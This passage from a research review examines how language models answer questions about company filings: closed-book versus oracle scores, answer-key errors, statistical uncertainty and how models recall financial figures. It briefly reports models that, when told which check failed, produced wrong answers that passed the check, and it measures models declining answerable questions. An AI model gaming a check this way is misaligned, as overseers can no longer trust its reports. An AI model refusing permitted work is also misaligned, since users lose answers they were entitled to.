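| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 42.3% / 105 | 42.4% / 105 | 54.4% / 72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 17.1% / 70 | 17.3% / 70 | – |

In the plain set-up, the ten models together gave 5,293 correct answers, 944 wrong ones that passed every check, and 73 that passed although the figure was on none of the pages. So about one in six answers that passed was wrong.

Of the 944, 57% had the right digits but the wrong scale or unit, and 30% came from the right line but the wrong period or column. One question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives for the nine months to September 30, 2025. Qwen3.5-9B quoted the correct line, which contains four figures, and answered −2,874. The gold answer is the next figure in that line, 3,145. The model's answer passed every check because the quotation was genuine and contained the number it gave. Nandula suggests making models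 also quote the column heading and the statement of units, which would address both kinds of error.

Accuracy was 79% for current-period figures in the main financial statements but 41% for figures in running text. Units were missing from some pages, such as a Boeing note that lists an impairment as "$178", but leaving out the 30 questions with this problem only lowered the share of scale and unit errors from 57% to 54%.

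Retrying made models a little more accurate, but it never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed the checks, and it clearly increased that number for four models. When Phi-4 retried 177 replies, 16 became wrong answers with acceptable quotations. Telling a model which check it failed seems to help it satisfy the check as much as it helps it find the right figure. Reasoning reduced these errors for all five models that offered it, though it used 8 to 67 times as much text. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell with reasoning, largely because it often hit the length limit before giving a usable answer.

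For quality control, an AI assistant reviewed 400 gold values and judged them all correct, but Nandula did not independently verify the whole sample. The error rates are also weak evidence about the strongest models, which are far larger than the ones tested. However, a misread column would pass the same check whichever model misread it.

### Errors in the answer keys

All of these methods depend on the gold answer being right. Tang and colleagues rechecked four existing sets of financial questions and changed between 10% and 30% of the items in each. In a version of FinQA with 795 questions, they corrected 55 answers (7%) and clarified 58 questions (another 7%).

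They then retested two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with the new key and stricter grading. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 61% to 87% and DeepSeek-V3 from 62% to 85%, which put R1 ahead. Since only 14% of the items had changed, at least 12 points of R1's gain must have come from something else, most likely clearer rules on units and formats.

Errors in the answer key lower high scores more than low ones. A model that answers nearly every question correctly loses a mark for nearly every wrong key, while a model that answers only 9% correctly loses few. Key errors therefore tend to make the gap between closed-book and open-book scores look smaller than it is.

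FinanceBench has a different kind of fault. Its gold answers appear both in the dataset and in the files with the models' replies. Tesseract Academy compared the two for 51 questions with numerical answers and found 15 mismatches, all on percentage questions and all by a factor of exactly 100. For example, it found 0.019 in the reply files where the dataset has 1.9%. The dataset does give 1.9% for Activision Blizzard's average capital spending as a share of revenue, but the count of mismatches is Tesseract Academy's own. The fault doesn't affect Islam and colleagues' scores, because people graded those replies, but it could mislead anyone who automatically grades new replies against the answers in the reply files.

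Tesseract Academy also reports that the evidence page numbers start at 0, whereas Islam and colleagues say they start at 1. In a test of search, this mismatch would cause the right page to be marked as a miss. The oracle condition is unaffected if researchers use the page text stored in the dataset. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) could use only 141 of the 150 public questions because some documents were missing.

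The harshest criticism of newer benchmarks comes from The Agentic Analyst, a blog by a former hedge fund analyst who works on a competing system. The blogger reports that 2.2% of the answers in FinRetrieval are wrong, mostly because of slips such as swapped digits, and that 12% of BigFinanceBench's public questions have problems. In one of these questions, a fund's managers receive more than the fund earned. Wang and colleagues had a second expert verify every reference answer, and 81% of the items drew substantive comments or edits, but the review still missed some problems if the blogger is right.

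For FrontierFinance, the blogger found problems with 163 of the 220 answer keys and judged 75 bad enough to fail a correct answer. For example, one key lists two cash machine makers as holding 27% and 32% of a $25.29 billion market, which would put their combined sales at about $15 billion, but it also lists their actual sales as $2.6 billion each. Another question is about the beer company Molson Coors' sales volumes, but 52 of its 53 essential data criteria are about revenue.

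In a third example, the answer key was probably one reported quarter out of date, not two as the blogger says. The question, dated October 9, 2025, asks about the debt of Simon Property Group, a shopping-centre owner, as of the latest reported quarter, and the key uses the quarter that ended in March. The September quarter had ended only nine days before the question's date, and companies take weeks to report, so the latest reported quarter was probably the one that ended in June.

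Zhang and colleagues describe two rounds of expert review, which is hard to reconcile with errors in three-quarters of the keys. The blogger tested the audit by mixing 73 flagged keys with 20 apparently sound ones and giving them, unlabelled, to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both models found problems in 67 of the flagged keys and 5 of the others. However, one rated 54 of the flagged keys as bad enough to fail a correct answer, while the other rated 29 that way. The evidence that many keys are flawed is fairly good, but the figure of 75 is much less certain. The blogger has published every judgement, so others can check them.

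### What 150 questions can show

Even with perfect grading, a small test leaves a lot to chance. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for the score it would get on a very large number of similar questions, is

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

GPT-4-Turbo answered 14 of 150 questions correctly in the closed-book condition, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.6% to 15.1%. In the oracle condition it answered 128 correctly, for an interval of 79% to 90%. The two intervals are far apart, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

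With the whole filing in the prompt, GPT-4-Turbo got 118 questions right and Anthropic's Claude 2 got 114, which is too close to show which model is better. Both answered the same questions, so the comparison depends on the questions that only one of them got right. If the models were equally good, each would have an even chance of being the one that got such a question right. In the case most favourable to GPT-4-Turbo, there were only four such questions and it got all four right. Even then, a split this lopsided in either direction would happen by chance 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 12.5% of the time.

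A lead of six questions, or 4 percentage points, is the smallest that could pass the usual 5% significance threshold, and only if the two models differed on no other question. If they differed on 30 questions, one model would need to get at least 21 of them right and the other at most 9, a lead of 8 points. Researchers need the results for each question to work this out, because the totals don't show how often the models disagreed.

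Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many questions. With 500 questions, Kim and Huang report margins of 2.6 to 4 points either way. Running the same questions again reduces the noise from a model's varying replies, but it doesn't enlarge the sample of questions. For this reason, *Bad Genius* (2026) averages repeated runs on each FinanceBench question before calculating an interval.

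The formula also treats the questions as independent, but they aren't fully independent because the 150 FinanceBench questions draw on only 84 documents, according to *AgenticRAG*. If a program garbles the tables in one filing, every question about that filing may fail, so these intervals are probably somewhat too narrow.

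## The closed-book test and the size of the gap

Islam and colleagues ran their experiment in November 2023 on GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2 and Llama2. They used five set-ups, ranging from closed book to the oracle condition, but did not test every model in all of them. For example, they tested Claude 2 only with long context and Llama2 only with the two kinds of vector store. When they gave a model a whole filing or the evidence pages, they tried the question both before and after the text. In total there were 16 configurations, seven of them with GPT-4-Turbo, which produced 2,400 answers to label by hand.

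Only GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo took the closed-book test. GPT-4 did worse overall than GPT-4-Turbo, and the researchers show its results only in a chart. They tried GPT-3.5 early on but dropped it because it performed much like GPT-4, only slightly worse. The comparison between answering from memory and answering with the right page therefore rests mainly on GPT-4-Turbo, which answered each question once.

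### GPT-4-Turbo in five set-ups

| Set-up | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Attempted accuracy | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed book | 14 (9%) | 5 | 131 | 74% | 0% |
| Shared vector store | 29 (19%) | 20 | 101 | 59% | 13% |
| One store per filing | 75 (50%) | 17 | 58 | 82% | 54% |
| Long context | 118 (79%) | 26 | 6 | 82% | 91% |
| Oracle | 128 (85%) | 22 | 0 | 85% | 100% |

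The closed-book gap is the model's accuracy in the oracle condition minus its accuracy with closed book:

(128 − 14) / 150 = 76 percentage points

The last column shows how much of that gap each set-up closes. With one store per filing, for instance, GPT-4-Turbo answered 61 more questions correctly than it did from memory, out of a possible 114:

(75 − 14) / (128 − 14) = 54%

Both scores come from the same 150 questions, so the margin of error on the gap depends on how many questions the model got right from memory but wrong when given the page. If there were none, the 95% margin is about 7 points either way. If the model got all 14 of the questions it had answered correctly from memory wrong when given the page, which is very unlikely, the margin is about 10 points.

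However, the gap depends on details of the set-up. The table uses the researchers' default order, with the text before the question. When they put the question first, GPT-4-Turbo's oracle score rose to 89%, which would make the gap about 80 points. The oracle score is therefore a useful reference point but not a strict upper limit, and a good enough system could recover more than 100% of the gap.

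The share recovered also doesn't distinguish wrong answers from refusals. Long context produced 104 more correct answers than closed book, but also 21 more wrong ones. Most users would accept that trade, though someone who can't check the figures might not.

### Ignorance and caution in the 9%

The results table in the FinanceBench paper gives 126 refusals for the closed-book test. This must be a misprint for 131. The counts for the three labels have to add up to 150, and the paper's total of 324 refusals across eight configurations is correct only if this one had 131. The printed percentage, 88%, also fits 131 much better than 126.

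GPT-4-Turbo attempted only 19 questions from memory and got 14 right. Its accuracy on attempted questions was 74%, compared with 59% when it used the shared vector store. The 95% interval is wide, from 51% to 88%, because there were so few attempts. Still, the model was clearly not inventing figures for most of the questions it couldn't answer.

The 74% can't be applied to the other 131 questions, because a cautious model mostly attempts the ones it finds easy. But the 9% can't be read as the share of answers stored in the model's weights either. Suppose GPT-4-Turbo would have got a share *g* of the refused questions right if the prompt had insisted on an answer. The gap would then have been

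76 − 87*g* percentage points

The gap would shrink to 67 points if *g* were 10%, and to 32 points if *g* were 50%. Islam and colleagues did not measure *g*, because they used the default system prompts and did not press the model to guess.

The refusals alone don't show whether the models had seen the answers in training. In the paper's example, a model declines a question about Boeing's production forecast, saying "I don't have real-time data access capabilities". This reply is about access to data, so the model might have given it whether or not it had seen the forecast in training.

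Some of the 14 correct answers may also have little to do with 10-Ks, since many of the stock questions need only general knowledge, such as what industry a company is in. The paper doesn't say how many of the 14 were like this. So the 9% may overstate how many figures GPT-4-Turbo could recall unprompted, and understate how many it could have produced if pressed to answer. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

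### The 81% failure rate

Other writers more often quote a different number from the same experiment. The paper's abstract reports that GPT-4-Turbo, used with a retrieval system, "incorrectly answered or refused to answer 81% of questions". This is the result for the shared vector store:

(20 + 101) / 150 = 81%

The failure rate was 91% in the closed-book test, 50% with one store per filing, and 21% with long context. The 81% failure rate includes questions the model declined to answer (67% of the total) as well as those it answered wrongly (13%).

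Later papers cite the figure without much of this context. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, writes that the best model on FinanceBench reached only 19% accuracy. That was GPT-4-Turbo's score in its worst open-book set-up, and it scored 79% when it had the whole filing. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) correctly attributes the 81% failure rate to GPT-4-Turbo with retrieval but leaves out that all the filings shared one store, so a reader could easily conclude that retrieval in general fails four times out of five.

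The press coverage had a similar problem from the start. Confino's (2023) *Fortune* article, *A startup tested if ChatGPT and other AI chatbots could understand SEC filings*, gives the correct counts for each set-up, but its headline says that the chatbots failed about 70% of the time and succeeded only "if told exactly where to look". The 70% matches Llama2's share of wrong answers with the shared store, but the failure rate across the eight configurations in the paper's main table was 53%. In the set-up where GPT-4-Turbo had the whole filing, it was not told where to look.

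Anand Kannappan, who co-wrote the paper and is chief executive of Patronus AI, the start-up behind FinanceBench, told Confino that a company with 10,000 documents would not keep 10,000 separate databases. This is a fair reason to test the shared store, and arguably to lead with it, but the result doesn't measure what the model could do with the right document.

### Closed-book tests since 2023

Nobody seems to have published a closed-book run of FinanceBench with a frontier model from 2025 or 2026. Researchers still use the 150 public questions, but as an open-book test, as *Bad Genius* did with GPT-5.4. The 9% is therefore a result for one model from 2023, and the best evidence about later models comes from other questions.

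A newer GPT-4o score of 31% on 100 FinanceBench questions is an open-book result, not a rerun of the closed-book test, because the model could search the web. Bustamante, in *ChatGPT-4o with search vs Fintool Chat*, reports that the model had no supporting documents, but also complains at length about the sites it used. Fintool's *An AI Just Outperformed Wall Street Analysts on SEC Filings* describes the result as GPT-4o "with internet search", and *Mafin2.5-FinanceBench* (2025), from the rival vendor VectifyAI, lists it the same way. The score also comes from a company that was selling a competing product, which it says scored 98% on the same questions, and Bustamante doesn't explain how the answers were graded.

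#### Rewritten FinQA questions

The closest repeat of the 2023 comparison is *T²-RAGBench* (2025). It has 23,088 questions from FinQA, ConvFinQA and a dataset related to TAT-QA. The researchers had a language model add details to the questions, such as the company's name and the year of the report, so that they would make sense without the original page. They then tested two open models, Llama 3.3-70B and QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before answering.

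| Model | Closed book | Best search method | Oracle | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | 5.1% | 40.9% | 72.7% | 67.6 points |
| QwQ-32B | 5.2% | 41.0% | 73.7% | 68.5 points |

The gap is nearly as large as GPT-4-Turbo's, and the best search method closed a little over half of the gap for both models. Reasoning made almost no difference to the closed-book score, which makes sense if the model is missing a figure rather than a calculation.

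Some of the rewritten questions are still unclear. According to *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (2026), experts checked a sample and judged that 83.9% of the rewritten questions could stand alone, up from 7.3% of the originals. Leaving out the unclear questions would raise Llama's closed-book score only from 5.1% to about 6%, even if all its correct answers were to clear questions.

A bigger limitation is that the scoring program marks any reply without a number as wrong, so a refusal counts the same as a bad guess. This makes the 5% ambiguous in the same way as GPT-4-Turbo's 9%, but here there are no separate counts of refusals and wrong answers to examine. Both models were also small enough, when compressed, to run on two graphics cards, so their results don't show what the strongest models of 2025 could recall.

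#### The Loong questions

Chen, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *From Crawled to Published*, tried harder to get answers from the model's memory. They took 100 questions about 10-Ks from Loong, a long-document benchmark. Half ask for a single fact, and most of the rest compare companies, for instance by asking which had the highest revenue.

OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered the questions without documents under two different prompts. The first prompt forbade it to use its own knowledge, so its score of 0% does not measure its memory. The second told it to answer from its own knowledge or reply "I don't know", and it got 0% of the single-fact questions and 6% of the comparisons right. When it received passages from the researchers' search system, it scored 79% and 63%. The second prompt did work on a set of questions drawn from Wikipedia, of which GPT-5-mini answered 67%.

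This is good evidence that GPT-5-mini could not readily recall these figures, but there are three reasons not to generalize from this result to 10-Ks as a whole.

- Many of the companies are very small. One of them, AIM ImmunoTech, is far less prominent than Boeing or PepsiCo.
- The researchers added the fiscal year, 2024, to the questions only for a separate test with web search. Without it, a model answering from memory may not have known which year's figure to give.
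- The model probably still declined a lot. The paper's table describes the second prompt as an instruction to always guess, but the wording allowed "I don't know". A typical comparison involved three filings, so picking a company at random should have been right about a third of the time on such questions, well above 6%.

Chen, Bilal and colleagues also never gave the model only the pages that held the answer, so their results don't provide a closed-book gap in the strict sense. Their closest test gave GPT-5-mini the complete filings, and it got 47% of the comparisons right, which is lower than its score with selected passages.

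#### When the search fails

Spörer offers a looser comparison across twenty models, most of them from 2025 and 2026. The test has 2,967 questions about annual reports from 22 countries, and for each question every model received the same five passages. The models answered 77.9% of the questions correctly when the passages were sufficient. On the 575 questions where the passages were insufficient, they answered 12.0% correctly.

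Spörer takes the drop as a sign that the models were answering from the text and not from memory. That is probably mostly right, but the 66-point difference is not a closed-book gap. The two scores come from different questions, and the questions for which a search program fails to find the right passages may also be harder to answer. An "insufficient" set of passages could still contain part of the answer, which would raise the lower score. But the task was to answer from the report, so a model may have left out a figure it remembered, which would reduce that score.

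#### How much models differ in caution

An accuracy score alone doesn't show whether a model answered wrongly or declined to answer. *MacroLens* (2026) gave models a company's ticker symbol and a date, asked for the closing price, and counted answers within 5% as correct. GPT-5.1 declined all 200 questions. Gemini-3-Flash gave a price for 111 of them and got 17 right, so its accuracy was 8.5% on all the questions and 15% on those it attempted.

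Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy is close to GPT-4-Turbo's 9% on FinanceBench, but Gemini-3-Flash often answered and was usually wrong, while GPT-4-Turbo rarely answered and was usually right when it did. GPT-5.1 could have scored zero whether it knew no prices or quite a few, and the only way to find out is to require an answer.

#### Earnings per share with refusals ruled out

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 large US companies. It gave them a company's name and a quarter, and asked for the company's diluted earnings per share (profit per share, counting shares the company may still have to issue) for that quarter. The models had no documents, web access or tools, and they had to give a number.

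The researchers first used thousands of dated multiple-choice questions to estimate when each model's financial knowledge ends. They could then compare how well each model recalled results that companies published before and after that date.

| Model | Correct, results published before | Correct, results published after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 87% | 31% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 52% | 25% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 40% | 30% |
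| Qwen3.8-27B | 21% | 14% |

The second column indicates how well a model can score by extrapolating from earlier quarters. GPT-5.6-Sol's score fell by 56 points from the first column to the second. An older model that answered the same questions as a control lost about 9 points, which suggests that the later quarters were somewhat harder to guess. The remaining 47 points are a reasonable estimate of what GPT-5.6-Sol gained from having seen the results. The scores of Claude-Haiku-5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B did not fall by clearly more than the control's, so much of their success in the first column may have come from extrapolation.

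The 87% and the 9% come from tests with different grading rules and questions, so the 87% does not update the 9%. Li and colleagues accepted any answer within $0.05 or 10% of the true figure, whichever was larger. If a company earned $2.00 a share, anything from $1.80 to $2.20 counted as correct, whereas FinanceBench's graders allowed only very small rounding errors. FinanceBench also asks about many figures that get less attention than earnings per share, and about ratios that combine them. Li and colleagues did not include an oracle condition, so their test does not measure the gap.

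Even so, this result means we can't safely assume that a current frontier model would score near 9% on FinanceBench from memory. Rerunning the test would take only the 150 public questions and two prompts, one that lets the model decline and one that requires an answer. But a high score would be hard to interpret because the questions and gold answers have been online since November 2023.

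## Why models recall so few figures from filings

Of the possible causes of a low closed-book score, the training cutoff is the easiest to test, because researchers can compare questions about results published before and after it. When Li and colleagues did this with earnings per share, having seen the results gave GPT-5.6-Sol an advantage of about 47 points. So the cutoff matters a lot for a model that knows the earlier figures well.

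The training cutoff explains much less of GPT-4-Turbo's 9% score on FinanceBench. The benchmark's template questions draw on 10-Ks for 2015 to 2022, and companies had published most of those reports at least a year before the test. Models also do badly on figures that are decades old, which the cutoff can't explain.

### 197,011 questions about revenue

Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of this, *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*. They took the annual revenue of 17,621 US-listed companies from 1980 to 2022 from Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts. Each of their 197,011 questions asked for one company's revenue in one financial year. They put every question to OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, without providing any documents. A program extracted the figure from each reply and counted it as correct if it was less than 10% away from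 the true value. Any other figure counted as a hallucination, and a reply without a figure counted as no answer.

Llama-3-70B, the larger Llama model, was right for 54.17% of companies when asked about 2017 but only 6.32% when asked about 1995. The SEC has offered listed companies' filings online since 1995, so the older figures were also available to anyone collecting training data. But a company's 2017 revenue probably appears in many more online news stories, stock-market pages and investor discussions than its 1995 revenue does.

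The mix of listed companies changes over time, which could have produced the trend by itself. To check, Shah and colleagues looked separately at 430 companies that were listed in all 43 years and found the same improvement towards recent years.

All four models did somewhat worse on 2021 and 2022 than on the three years before, and the researchers don't explain why. GPT-4o's training data ran to about the end of September 2023, by which time most companies had reported their 2022 results. One possible reason is that the later figures had appeared in fewer filings. Income statements in 10-Ks usually show three years, so revenue for 2020 appears in the reports for 2020, 2021 and 2022, but most companies had printed their 2022 revenue in only one 10-K by September 2023.

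### Company size, right answers and wrong ones

Shah and colleagues also estimated how a company's market value (its share price times the number of shares) affects the probability *p* of a correct answer:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + β × log₁₀(market value) + an adjustment for the year

For Llama-3-70B, β is 1.0091, so the odds of a correct answer are e^1.0091 ≈ 2.7 times as high for a company worth ten times as much. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. Multiplying by 2.7 gives 0.30, which is a chance of about 23%. Another tenfold increase in value would raise the chance to about 46%.

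| Model | β for a correct answer | Odds multiplied by | β for a hallucination | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0546 | 2.9 | 0.6053 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.0091 | 2.7 | 0.1914 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.2879 | 3.6 | 0.5222 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9209 | 2.5 | 0.0964 | 1.1 |

Models also hallucinated more often about larger companies. Correct and wrong figures can both become more common because a model can also give no figure at all. Suppose a model gives a figure for 20 out of 100 small companies and gets 10 right, and gives one for 60 out of 100 large companies and gets 40 right. It gives 20 wrong figures for the large companies and only 10 for the small ones, even though its accuracy on the questions it attempts is higher for the large companies (67% compared with 50%). Shah and colleagues suggest that models are more confident about large companies and recent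 years, which would lead them to give more figures, including wrong ones.

Their year-by-year hallucination rate makes the increase look steeper, because it leaves correct answers out of the denominator. In the example, the rate would triple from 10/90 (11%) to 20/60 (33%).

Models also did better on companies with more shareholders on the trading app Robinhood, more downloads of their SEC filings and more readable reports. But the researchers tested these characteristics one at a time, and large companies tend to have more shareholders and downloads anyway. None of these measures, including market value, directly counts how often a figure appears in the training data.

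To limit cost, Shah and colleagues tested GPT-4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a smaller set of 8,600 questions. The set covered 200 companies for each year, split equally among four size bands from under $100 million to over $10 billion. All three models showed the same pattern. They answered more questions correctly for recent years and larger companies, but they also hallucinated more for larger companies. GPT-4.5 was not significantly more accurate than GPT-4o, but it hallucinated less for the most recent years. FinMA-7B, a small model adapted for finance, almost always returned either nothing or a number without a unit.

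The pattern also appears outside finance. When the researchers asked Llama-3-70B how many points Spanish football clubs had won in a season, it was more accurate for recent seasons and for clubs that had finished higher in the table.

### Why rare facts are hard to learn

More direct evidence about rarity comes from academic references. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly works on each of 24 topics. They then checked the title, authors, year and other details of every reference. Some topics had millions of works and others fewer than 50. For 16 models of known size, they fitted the formula

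quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

where *P* is the number of parameters (weights) in the model, *S* is the number of works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Model size and topic size together explain 60% of the variation in quality.

In the middle of the curve, a Llama model with ten times as many parameters scores about 0.22 higher, while a model scores about 0.08 higher on a topic with ten times as many works. At these slopes, a model would have to be about 2.3 times as large to score as well on a topic with a tenth as many works, and about 12 times as large for one with a thousandth as many.

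Smith and colleagues attribute this to interference. A model has far more facts to store than independent directions to store them in, so the facts overlap. The model can recall a fact when the fact's signal is stronger than the interference. Each repetition in training strengthens the signal, and a larger model has less interference between facts. The data fit this account but don't prove it, partly because a topic with more literature also has more separate facts to learn.

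Even small models can recall common facts. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), most models with at least 1.4 billion parameters could name at least 85% of the capitals and official languages in the test. Most figures in a 10-K are far less common. Journalists and analysts repeat a large company's revenue many times, but a number in the notes about leases may appear in only a handful of documents.

The main obstacle is probably learning a figure from very few repetitions, rather than finding space to store it. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate that models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. A five-digit figure takes about 17 bits. Storing only the digits of a thousand figures for each of the 197,011 company-years in Shah and colleagues' data would therefore take about 1.7 billion parameters, or 2.4% of Llama-3-70B. The real requirement is higher because the model would also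 have to store which company, year and item each figure belongs to.

### Exact values

A vague memory is often enough to answer a question about what a company makes, but not one about its costs. Shah and colleagues accept figures within 10% of the correct one, which is generous. Boeing's total costs in 2020 were only 1.2% higher than in 2022, so a model that confused the two years would have passed under the same rule.

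They also repeated the GPT-4o analysis with tolerances of 5% and 20%. The effect of company size barely changed, but the chance of an acceptable answer rose with the tolerance. For a company worth $10 billion in the baseline year, their fitted equations imply that GPT-4o would give an acceptable answer about 8% of the time with a 5% tolerance, 16% with 10% and 26% with 20%. If the model had either memorised the exact figure or learned nothing about it, these percentages would be much closer together. Many of its acceptable answers must therefore have been approximate, and FinanceBench's stricter graders would have rejected most of those.

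### Ratios and averages

Shah and colleagues chose revenue partly because a ratio would have tested both recall of the figures and arithmetic. Many FinanceBench questions require both. If a model recalls each figure with probability *p*, independently of the others, it recalls all *k* figures in a calculation with probability *p*ᵏ.

If a model recalls each figure with probability *p* = 1/2, it has both figures for a ratio (1/2)² = 25% of the time. FinanceBench's question about Activision Blizzard's capital spending as a share of revenue requires a three-year average, and the model would have all six figures (1/2)⁶ = 1.6% of the time. A model that recalled 87% of individual figures would have all six only 43% of the time. To answer 85% of such questions correctly, matching GPT-4-Turbo's score in the oracle condition, a model would need to recall about 97% of individual figures, assuming perfect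 arithmetic.

The chances are unlikely to be fully independent, because a model that has learned one figure for a company has probably learned others. In the extreme case, a model might recall every figure for half of the companies and none for the rest. It would then answer half of all questions correctly, however many figures each one needed. The true success rate for a three-year ratio is therefore between 1.6% and 50% when *p* is one half.

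A model can also get a ratio roughly right without recalling either figure, since many ratios change little from year to year. PepsiCo's depreciation and amortisation was 3.6% of revenue in 2020 and 3.4% in 2021. But when a model recalls both figures approximately, the ratio can be further off than either of them. If the top figure is 10% too high and the bottom one 10% too low, the ratio is 22% too high.

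### Facts that are stored but hard to recall

A wrong answer could mean that the model never learned the fact, or that it learned the fact but failed to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They collected 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave 13 models the original text up to the point where each fact appeared. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it, either by continuing the text or by answering a question about it. They then asked four ordinary questions about the fact, without the text, and counted it as known only if the model usually answered every one correctly.

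GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall about a quarter to a third when they had to answer immediately. Rarity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. It could immediately recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most-visited pages.

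When the models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't immediately recall. Reasoning helped much less with facts they had not stored. If the models had never stored the figures in the closed-book *T²-RAGBench* questions, this could explain why reasoning didn't help there.

Calderon and colleagues warn that Wikipedia facts are relatively prominent and that their results may not apply to other texts. Even rarely visited Wikipedia pages are copied unusually often, so the 95–98% result is weak evidence of how many 10-K figures a model has stored.

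*Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (Kusuma, Qorib and Ng, 2026) examined the training data of Pythia, an older open model whose developers have published that data. About 95% of the paper's trivia questions had an answer in the data, according to a model that judged the documents. Pythia answered 31% of these questions correctly. When the researchers gave it similar passages from its own training data, it answered 41% correctly without further training. So a model can fail a question even when the answer was in its training data, and a low closed-book score doesn't show that a filing was missing from that data.

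Other researchers look for stored answers in the probabilities a model assigns to possible replies. In *Inside-Out* (2025), models sometimes ranked the right answer above every wrong one but failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* that the right answer was Llama-3-8B's first choice for 17.2% of questions and among its first five for 57.9%. However, they counted a token as right if it shared three consecutive characters with the answer. This test is lenient, and it would be especially unreliable for long figures, where three digits can easily match by chance.

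### Training models to decline

Developers also train models to decline questions they might get wrong. In one method that Kusuma and colleagues tested, further training on pairs of replies makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely. If the training data contains the answer, the right answer is preferred to "I don't know". If it doesn't, "I don't know" is preferred to a wrong answer.

Teaching a model which questions to decline is hard. Pythia gave its answers very similar probabilities whether or not the necessary information was in its training data, and it still rarely declined the right questions after being trained to do so. Making such a model more cautious will probably remove some correct answers along with the wrong ones.

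Tao and colleagues measured a similar loss when a prompt allowed models to answer "unsure", though its size varied by model and subject. They blocked that reply so that the models had to give another. On questions about the most popular entities in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, Llama-3-70B's share of correct answers roughly doubled, from 11.2% to 23.0%. Llama-2-70B's share rose only from 16.0% to 18.3% on those questions, and it didn't rise at all on questions about films.

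*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) shows how much recent models differ. The benchmark has 6,000 closed-book questions in six fields, including business, and its prompt tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Numbers must be correct to the last significant figure, so an answer of 25 is graded only partly right when the correct figure is 24.8. The table is calculated from the paper's scores.

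| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% |

All of these models had the same instructions, so the differences come from the models. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 16% partly because it often declined to answer, which also partly explains GPT-4-Turbo's 9% on FinanceBench. Haiku declined more often than GPT-5, but the answers it gave were no more reliable (42% were correct, compared with 44% of GPT-5's), presumably because it also knew less.

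GPT-5.1 had the best balance of correct and wrong answers on the business questions. These questions are the closest to financial filings, but they cover business knowledge in general, so the result doesn't measure how well GPT-5.1 recalls figures from 10-Ks.

Besides leading models to refuse questions, this later training may make them lose some facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites evidence of such losses during fine-tuning, the stage in which developers teach models how to respond to users.

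### Is scale closing the gap?

Larger models recall more. *Memory vs. Context?* reports that accuracy on six kinds of fact rose from 13% for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters to 53% for one with 12 billion. Jackson and colleagues also found that larger open models were more accurate, but did not find that they were consistently less likely to give a wrong answer when they couldn't recall the right one.

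Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that larger size mainly helps a model store facts. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of facts that a model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. As the models grew, a larger share of their errors were failures to recall facts they had stored.

The best scores have risen quickly since then. In November 2025, no model got more than 39% of the AA-Omniscience questions right. On the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79%. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the rise isn't due to an easier test. The current version has 3,000 questions, and models still answer without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Leaked questions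 probably don't explain the rise either, since models score almost the same on the published questions as on the private ones. Some of the rise may come from better training data or longer reasoning, so it doesn't measure the effect of size alone.

Claude Fable 5.2's net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67. It must therefore get about 12% of the questions wrong, more than half of those it doesn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon gives a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

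Good evidence of progress on 10-K figures exists only for well-known companies. GPT-5.6-Sol's 87% on earnings per share came from a test of 50 large companies with a fairly generous tolerance. If it had an 87% chance of being right about a company worth $100 billion, and its odds fell as steeply for smaller companies as Llama-3-70B's did, its chance would be about 71% at $10 billion, 47% at $1 billion and 24% at $100 million. The slope may well be different for newer models. Testing one of them on Shah and colleagues' revenue questions, which cover both small and large companies, would show whether it is.

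## Memorised figures and leaked test questions

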